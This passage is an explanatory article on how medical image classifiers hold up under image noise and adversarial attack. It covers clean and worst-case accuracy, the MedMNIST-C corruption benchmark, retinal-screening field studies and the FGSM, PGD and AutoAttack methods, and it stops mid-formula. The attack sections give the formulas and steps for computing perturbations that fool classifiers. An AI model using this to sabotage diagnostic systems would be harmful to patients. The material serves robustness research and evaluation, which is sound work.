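# Medical image classifiers under noise and adversarial attack: clean accuracy, worst-case accuracy and clinical use

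## What do clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy measure?

A medical image classifier is a model that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal scan or a photograph of a mole, and outputs a diagnosis. Most are deep neural networks, which compute the diagnosis through a long chain of simple calculations. Developers set the numbers in those calculations, called weights, by training the model on images that doctors have labelled. They then test it on images not used in training, and the share it classifies correctly is its accuracy. Researchers call accuracy on unaltered test images clean accuracy, and people usually judge diagnostic models by it.

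Clean accuracy can overstate how well a model will perform in practice. Clinical images may be noisy, blurred or heavily compressed, and an attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small to see. Worst-case accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within a fixed limit. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus worst-case accuracy.

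### From pixels to a diagnosis

The model receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for greyscale and three for colour, and outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis. For a yes-or-no question, somebody has to pick a threshold above which the answer counts as yes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this choice should rest on medical reasons, not statistical ones.

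The worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX uses clinical and ultrasound findings rather than raw pixels, but its results are counted the same way as an image classifier's. The example uses a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one. Among 894 patients, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and cleared the other 296.

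Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, here 710 of 894 (79%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as disease-free, here 296 of 460 (64%). The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91.

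Accuracy misleads when a disease is rare. If one patient in a hundred has it, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem, but it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. They recommend reporting AUROC together with a check on the probabilities themselves and a measure of clinical benefit, and they warn against relying on accuracy at all.

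Robustness studies nevertheless mostly count right and wrong answers, so their figures have the same problem. The model that calls everybody healthy has a clean accuracy of 99%, a worst-case accuracy of 99% and a robustness gap of zero. For a diagnostic model, computing worst-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity separately would be more informative and would require no new mathematics.

The standard measures also don't test robustness. *RadioGuide-DCN*, which introduces a medical image classifier, uses accuracy, AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, and describes the four as accounting for "accuracy, robustness, and clinical significance". But calculating them doesn't require altering any images.

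### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is any change to an image's pixel values that leaves the correct diagnosis the same. Researchers usually measure its size with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to thousands of dimensions. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm allowed in a test.

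An 8-bit greyscale image has 256 brightness levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 to scale them from 0 to 1, so one level equals 1/255. Under an L-infinity budget of ε = 1/255, each pixel of an 8-bit image may stay the same or move one level up or down. Even this small budget allows a very large number of images. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and with three options for each, the number of possible images has nearly 24,000 digits.

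A worst-case accuracy figure means little without its norm and its ε, because the same ε allows very different changes under L2 and L-infinity. If every pixel of that image moves by one level, the L2 norm of the change is 224/255, or about 0.88. An L2 budget of 0.88 would also allow an attacker to shift a four-by-four patch by 56 levels and leave the rest of the image unchanged. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which concentrates on L-infinity budgets, notes that the regions that matter in a medical image often occupy only a few pixels. Changing a patch that small might therefore erase the finding itself, and the image would then no longer support the original diagnosis.

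Norm budgets are a convenience, as researchers who use them acknowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call them "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They argue, however, that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) object that nothing guarantees that an image found by searching within a norm budget looks like anything a scanner would produce.

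An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that barely perceptible changes could make deep image classifiers fail.

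### Ten images, five perturbations

Let xᵢ be the i-th of n test images and δ a perturbation. Let correct(·) equal 1 if the model's answer for an image is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

worst-case accuracy at ε = (1/n) × Σᵢ ( minimum of correct(xᵢ + δ) over all δ with norm at most ε )

The minimum is 1 if the model is right under every allowed perturbation and 0 otherwise. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because "no change" is an allowed perturbation.

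Suppose the budget allowed only five perturbations besides no change, A to E, and the model gave these results on ten images (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

| Image | Unaltered | A | B | C | D | E | Right under all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
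| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

Clean accuracy is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Average accuracy under perturbation is 38 right answers out of 50, or 76%. Worst-case accuracy is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and the robustness gap is 50 percentage points.

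Perturbations A and D do the most damage, but each leaves seven images correctly classified, so a tester who ran all five perturbations and reported the worst column of the table would report 70% instead of 40%. The 70% figure is too high because it averages over images before taking the minimum, whereas an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme case in which n attacks each break a different one of n images. The worst single attack then has an error rate of only 1/n, although the attacker can break every image. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the image-by-image figure. However, the formula in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) puts the minimum outside the average, which read literally describes one perturbation for all images.

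### Why attacks and proofs give only bounds

The table is easy to fill in for five perturbations, but impossible when the number of perturbations is 24,000 digits long. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the exact calculation as computationally intractable even for a single given network. Researchers therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the true figure.

To bound worst-case accuracy from above, testers run an attack, an algorithm that searches within the budget for a perturbation that causes an error. A successful search proves that the image counts as wrong, but a failed one may have missed a damaging perturbation. The share of images still classified correctly after the attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. In the table, a tester who knew only of A and B would find images 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 still classified correctly and report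 60%, when the true figure is 40%.

Published worst-case accuracies are often too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a stronger combination of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured a lower accuracy than the paper had reported in all cases but one, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. A published worst-case accuracy that was measured with attacks is best read as an upper bound that stronger attacks may lower.

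To bound worst-case accuracy from below, researchers try to prove mathematically that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer for a particular image. An image certainly counts if the answer is right and they find a proof. Without a proof, the image may still be safe, and the method may be too weak to show it. Certified accuracy is the share of images with both a right answer and a proof, which makes it a lower bound. If a method could certify only images 1, 2 and 3 in the table, certified accuracy would be 30%. Combined with the upper bound of 60%, this would place worst-case accuracy between 30% and 60%.

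*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) draws the contrast: a figure from attacks guarantees accuracy only against the attacks that somebody ran, while a certified figure holds against any attacker who keeps to the norm budget. Even so, as Carlini and colleagues caution, such a proof usually concerns a specific set of test images. It carries no guarantee for the next patient's scan. (Papers that count errors instead of correct answers swap the words, so that an attack gives a lower bound on the error rate.)

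### Noise, attack and shift

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption accuracy as average accuracy over a set of ordinary degradations, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. They built a test set of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five severities. The 76% in the ten-image example treats perturbations A to E as equally likely. If A made up nine-tenths of the perturbations a clinic's equipment produced, and the others shared the rest equally, the average would fall to about 71%. The worst-case figure would stay at 40% because it does not depend on how likely each perturbation is.

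Testers can estimate a classifier's average accuracy by random sampling, but they can't reliably find its worst case that way. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Szegedy and colleagues compared tailored changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. For one small network, tailored changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (on a 0-to-1 scale) reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

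Random and adversarial distortions can also be of the same kind. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tests classifiers with artificial snow. Heavy random snow had little effect on them, but lighter snow with flakes optimised to mislead them caused confident errors.

A model can also be judged by a standard between the average and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) consider the worst case too conservative and train models to withstand most perturbations instead of all. If "most" meant at least four of the five perturbations in the table, the model would score 80%.

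Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. The new images may come from another maker's scanner, an older population, or a hospital where the disease is more common. The formula above does not apply because there is no original image to compare with, no δ and no budget. The loss in accuracy has to be measured on images from the new setting. Corruption and shift can occur together, as when a new hospital has a noisier scanner, but good results on a test for one problem are weak evidence about the others. For example, a model may do equally well in three hospitals and still fail on nearly every image that an attacker has altered.

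Developers of medical models often do not run these tests. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models, large general-purpose models trained on medical data, and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, found for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. Xian and colleagues do not accept this as a guarantee, because nobody generally knows how the datasets are related. Only 9.8% of the models were evaluated on data from external sites.

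### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The norm and ε cover what the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, and must either send the model images and study its outputs or build a substitute model and make adversarial examples on it. Those examples often fool the target too, an effect known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their examples fooled networks trained on entirely different images. NIST also recognises "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

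NIST considers black-box attacks more practical than white-box ones, but researchers mostly test with white-box attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and the reverse does not hold. Worst-case accuracy depends only on the model, the test images and the budget. An attacker's knowledge affects how many of the model's existing failures the attacker finds, so a black-box attack that breaks few images may reflect a poor search more than a robust model.

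## How much accuracy is lost to ordinary noise and poor image quality?

Noise, blur and bad lighting can reduce a diagnostic model's accuracy by a few percentage points or by more than half, depending on the fault, its severity and the model. Most of these figures come from researchers degrading good images by computer and retesting the model, because a blurred scan from a real clinic rarely comes with a sharp copy for comparison. Poor images can also leave patients without a result, because many systems return no diagnosis for images they rate as too poor.

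### How faults arise and how researchers simulate them

A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section from the counts. The counts vary at random, and the variation matters more when there are fewer photons, so cutting the dose to a quarter roughly doubles the noise. A faithful simulation of this noise adds random variation to the raw counts and then repeats the reconstruction, which produces streaks and grain that extend across neighbouring pixels. Adding an independent random number to each pixel of the finished image is much easier but doesn't reproduce that texture.

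An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies instead of pixels, a few at a time, often over several minutes. If the patient moves partway through, the earlier and later measurements record the body in different positions, and the image shows blurred edges and faint displaced copies called ghosts. To simulate this, researchers shift or rotate a clean image, compute the frequencies of both versions, mix the two sets and convert the mixture back into an image.

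Wrong exposure makes an X-ray too dark, too bright or too low in contrast. Researchers simulate this by rescaling the pixel values or by gamma correction, which raises each value (on a 0-to-1 scale) to a power. A power of 0.5 turns a dark grey of 0.25 into a mid-grey of 0.5 and leaves pure black and pure white unchanged.

Blur and uneven light degrade photographs of the retina and skin. Software simulates defocus by averaging each pixel with those in a disc around it, and motion blur by averaging along a line. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits, places this line at random. In pathology, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary between laboratories and scanners. Simulations change the colour saturation and add stray stain or air bubbles. Compression is the easiest fault to reproduce, because saving an image as a low-quality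 JPEG discards fine detail just as it would in a hospital archive.

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, assembled many of these faults into one benchmark. It covers 12 public datasets and assigns each type of image the corruptions that its equipment tends to produce:

| Images | Noise | Blur | Brightness and colour | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness, contrast | Gamma correction |
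| Skin lesions | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness, contrast | Black corners, overlaid characters |
| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower brightness, lower contrast | None |
| Pathology slides, blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness, contrast, saturation | Stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT) | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower contrast | None |
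| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness, lower contrast | None |
| Tissue microscopy | Impulse | Gaussian | Brightness, contrast | None |

The benchmark also applies JPEG compression and pixelation to every dataset. Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel, and shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white. Speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels and is typical of ultrasound. The benchmark contains no MRI, and its CT noise is a simple kind applied to finished images.

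### What MedMNIST-C measures

Each corruption has five levels of severity. The skin dataset has 15 corruptions, counting brightening and darkening separately, so the model is tested on 75 altered copies of the test set. Because some diagnoses are much rarer than others, Di Salvo and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracies on each diagnosis. If the only possible labels are healthy and diseased, a model that labels everyone healthy has a balanced accuracy of only 50%, however rare the disease. Balanced error is 100% minus balanced accuracy.

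Some corruptions are harder than others for every model, so the benchmark divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = 100 × (the model's balanced error, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's balanced error, summed over the same five)

A second score, the relative corruption error, measures how much accuracy a model loses to corruption by first subtracting its error on clean images. Suppose a model has balanced errors of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% at the five severities, and AlexNet has 25, 30, 40, 50 and 55%. The sums are 150 and 200, so the model's corruption error is 75. If the clean errors are 10% for the model and 20% for AlexNet, subtracting them at each severity leaves a total of 100 points for both. The relative corruption error is therefore 100, which means the model degrades as much as AlexNet even though it makes fewer mistakes.

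The main results, averaged over all 12 datasets, were:

| Model | Clean balanced accuracy | Corrupted balanced accuracy | Loss in points | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
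| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

Clean accuracy was a poor guide to corrupted accuracy. AlexNet and ViT-B/16 differed by 0.2 points on clean images but by 9.1 points on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The other four models are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. ResNet-50 did worse than the older AlexNet, although it usually does better on everyday photographs. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the medical training sets, some of which have fewer than 1,000 images, may explain this.

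Relative corruption error can mislead because it averages ratios, so a corruption that barely affects AlexNet can produce a huge ratio and dominate the result. VGG-16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its score of 114 suggests that it lost more. The ratios also don't show which faults do the most harm. ResNet-50 scored 177 on compression and pixelation and 95 on faults such as air bubbles and black corners, but those scores only compare it with AlexNet on each group. The loss in points is easier to interpret, and it ranged from 7 to 20 for these five models.

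Losses can be much smaller. *MedMamba* (2024), which introduces a medical image classifier, includes tests on four datasets with simulated interference. The most damaging interference for blood cells was a change in colour temperature, which lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 95.1%. But blood cells seem to be an easy subject. On corrupted images in MedMNIST-C, a ResNet-18 with no special training had an AUROC of 0.98 for blood cells and 0.66 for chest X-rays. A developer's choice of dataset, corruptions and their strength can greatly affect how robust a model looks.

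### The probability of a correct answer

Severity varies continuously in practice, and five fixed levels are a crude sample of it. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, estimate how likely a model is to classify an image correctly after a random perturbation. For an image x with correct diagnosis y,

probabilistic robustness of x = probability that model(x + δ) = y, for a random δ with norm at most γ

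Here γ has the same role as the budget ε, and a stated probability distribution determines how often each δ occurs. A tester estimates the probability by drawing many perturbations and counting correct answers. With 100 draws, the standard error for one image is at most 5 percentage points. If 300 independent draws produce no mistakes, the tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for that image is below 1%.

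Zhang and colleagues took their sampling procedure from PRBench, an earlier benchmark of theirs. They do not state the number of draws, the value of γ or the distribution of severities, so their figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. Their experiments cover only PathMNIST, one of the datasets in MedMNIST v2, although they describe the study as an evaluation on MedMNIST v2. PathMNIST contains images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with 7,180 for testing. They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

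ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its average probabilistic robustness was about 77% for darker images and for altered colour saturation, 66% for defocus, 63% for brighter images, and 40% for motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy and did 6 points better under defocus, but it was no better with altered saturation and reached only 41% under motion blur. Stain deposits and pixelation did comparatively little harm to either model.

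This kind of average is corruption accuracy with random severities. In the ten-image example from the previous section, with perturbations A to E equally likely, probabilistic robustness is 100% for images 1 to 4, 80% for images 5 to 8, 40% for image 9 and zero for image 10. The mean is 76%, the same as the average accuracy calculated there, but the measure also gives a separate value for each image. Two models could both average 90%, one because it fails on a tenth of the perturbations for every patient, the other because it always fails for one patient in ten. Taking the photograph again would usually help in the first case and never in the second. Zhang and colleagues report only averages, so readers can't use their results to tell these cases apart.

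Blur also did disproportionate damage in a 2024 experiment on chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels. Ten network architectures, trained on clean images, misclassified about 15% of unaltered test images on average. The error rate rose as the experimenters rotated, tilted or blurred a larger share of the test set. Gaussian noise had a weaker effect, and changes in contrast had almost none. Yet on a standard scale of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, the blurred images were the closest to the originals at 0.83, compared with 0.68 for noise and 0.63 for contrast. The visible degradation of an image is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will classify it. Retraining on a mixture of clean and degraded images recovered much of the lost accuracy.

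### Images that clinics cannot use

The best-known field evidence concerns Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. They found that poorly resourced clinics struggled to produce images that met its quality thresholds. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The developers had set the threshold to protect accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

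Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes even when the photographs looked healthy to the nurse. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blur or dark areas might hide features needed for a diagnosis, but that clinicians differ over which images they can read. The team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

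A prospective Thai study of 7,651 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. It also reports a referral rate of 31.5%, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't isolate the effect of poor image quality.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites that used Google's system. The system classed 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for ophthalmologists. Its rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger ones, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common with age. Among gradable photographs, sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. These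 two figures may be slightly too high, since the study left out images on which the three graders could not agree. The clinics referred patients with ungradable photographs to specialists, so rejections took up specialists' time but did not leave disease unexamined.

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, calculated how the detection rate changes when rejected patients are counted. At a German diabetes centre, 1,716 patients had an eye examination by an ophthalmologist and, where possible, photographs without pupil-widening drops. The commercial system IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 had missing or incomplete images. IDx-DR detected 90.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy among those whose images it could analyse, but 52.7% when all patients were counted.

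Of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, 130 (42%) had no result, compared with 441 (31%) of the other 1,403. Sensitivity on readable images was therefore measured in a healthier group than the one that came to be screened. Poor photographs caused some of the missing results, as an ophthalmologist could read those of only 71% of patients.

Poschkamp and colleagues ran a second system, RetCAD, on the same photographs. It flags poor images but still scores them, and its accuracy rose with image quality. They then compared the two systems, assuming an ophthalmologist would examine every patient with a positive result or no usable result. IDx-DR would send 900 patients for examination and miss 2 severe cases. RetCAD at its manufacturer's settings would send 369 and miss 13. With a lower referral threshold, RetCAD would send 766 and miss 2, but the researchers chose that threshold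 using the same patients, so it may perform worse on others.

A system can also accept images that are too poor to read. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study that included a trial at an Indian community health centre, covers 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of them ungradable, 21 because of cataracts. The AI system rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract. A confident diagnosis from an unreadable photograph may be worse than a rejection, because it doesn't prompt anyone to look again.

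Image quality remained a practical problem in 2026. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot in which lay health workers learned to photograph retinas in community clinics. The AI tools could not use inexact images, so some patients might have needed a second appointment. The workers needed several weeks of on-site help before they felt confident.

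### Checking the image before the diagnosis

Automated quality control is a separate step that checks images before they reach the diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools called AutoQC and draws on data from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC standardises brightness, removes text, crops borders, corrects rotation and scores image quality. It is meant to clean the large collections that developers use for training, and it flags doubtful images for a radiologist to review.

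The quality score caught only 34.0% of poor images but passed 96.7% of acceptable ones. Most of the poor images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the test datasets. When Selby and colleagues excluded images with those defects, the score caught every remaining poor image, including blurred and low-contrast ones. A quality checker's performance can thus depend heavily on whether its designers anticipated the defects in the images. AutoQC also took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card, which would be inconvenient in a busy X-ray room.

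Checking image quality at the scanner could be more useful to patients, because staff could retake a bad image before the patient leaves. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* describes two networks that separated optimal from suboptimal X-rays with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.95. The networks don't yet identify the fault, such as a rotated patient, a cut-off lung or poor exposure, which a radiographer would need to know to correct it in the retake.

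### Small test images and full-size scans

Standard MedMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, and MedMNIST-C uses a 224 by 224 version. If a chest X-ray covers 40 centimetres, one pixel spans about 1.8 millimetres in the larger version and 14 millimetres in the smaller. A nodule 5 millimetres wide would be about three pixels across at 224 and would fit inside one pixel at 28. Experiments at these sizes provide little evidence about whether noise hides small findings, since shrinking the image may already have erased them.

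Shrinking an image also reduces its noise. Reducing an X-ray from 2,240 to 224 pixels across averages each block of 100 pixels into one, which cuts independent pixel noise to a tenth. Much of the real grain is therefore gone before the benchmark adds its own noise, and a score at severity 3 does not correspond to any particular radiation dose or exposure setting on a full-size system.

MedMNIST-C also applies one corruption at a time and gives each equal weight. A hurried photograph of an eye with a cataract may be dark, blurred and badly framed at once, and a clinic may see that combination every day but almost never see impulse noise. Di Salvo and colleagues based their severities on published descriptions of imaging faults and did not compare the models with doctors reading the same corrupted images, so some errors at the highest severity may come from images that nobody could diagnose.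 Researchers could measure the loss in accuracy directly by running the clinical system at full resolution on paired scans of the same patient, one good and one poor.

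## How are targeted attacks computed, and how far do they lower accuracy?

An attacker who knows a diagnostic model's weights can usually bring its accuracy down to zero, or nearly so, by changing each pixel by a few brightness levels. The exceptions are models that developers have trained to resist attack. Without the weights, an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. The results of that range from total failure of the target to almost no effect. (Researchers also use "targeted" in a narrower sense, for an attack that aims at one particular wrong diagnosis. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong diagnosis.)

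### The fast gradient sign method

Developers train a classifier using a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. During training, software calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each pixel value.

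Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this calculation into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε × sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y) )

Here x is the image, y its correct diagnosis, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1, so the attack brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever raises the loss. The steepness of the slope doesn't matter, because an L-infinity budget allows every pixel to change by up to ε, however little it affects the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one training step on that image.

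In the original experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in its answers was 97.6%. This ε is a quarter of the brightness range, so the change is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

### A linear example with 150,528 inputs

A linear classifier shows how tiny changes add up. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image "diseased" if the total is above zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is ε = 1/255, or one brightness level.

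The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

worst-case change = 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Random noise of the same size moves each input up or down one level at the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel. The average change is zero, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

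typical random change = √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The attack changes the score 388 times as much as the noise typically does, although both move every input by one level. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 3 means a 95% probability of disease. The attack lowers the score to −2.9 and the probability to 5%, while the noise typically shifts the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For noise to change the score with a standard deviation of 5.9, it would have to move each input by one and a half times the whole range from black to white. A model can therefore do well on every noise test in the previous section and still fail under attack.

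For a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Medical deep networks show the same contrast between noise and attack, even though they are not linear. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, computed FGSM perturbations and then shuffled them, moving the same values to different pixels. A retinal model's AUROC was 0.86 on clean images, 0.85 with the shuffled perturbations and 0.44 with the unshuffled ones. The corresponding figures were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55 for chest X-rays, and 0.87, 0.87 and 0.56 for pathology slides.

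### Projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the slope at the original image and assumes that it holds for the whole step. In a deep network the slope changes along the way, so a single large step can miss the most damaging perturbations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, helped to make it the standard attack:

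xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget. Under the L-infinity norm, any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the limit. (The attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 120, with a budget of four levels and a step of three. The first step moves the pixel to 123. The second would move it to 126, but the projection brings it back to 124. By then the other pixels have also moved, which may reverse this pixel's slope. If so, the third step lowers it to 121.

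Attackers often run the search from several random points inside the budget, in case one run gets stuck on a low peak in the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The resulting perturbations were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better, and called PGD a universal "first-order" adversary for this reason. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

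### Why AutoAttack became the usual test

PGD proved less reliable against models with defences. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to the use of a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of this loss is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's final scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing any of its answers. In one published defence, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again, and the measured robustness fell.

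Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy begins with a step of 2ε. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss aims at up to nine wrong answers in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack changes square regions at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so a vanishing gradient doesn't stop it.

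An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The second loss has this basic form:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

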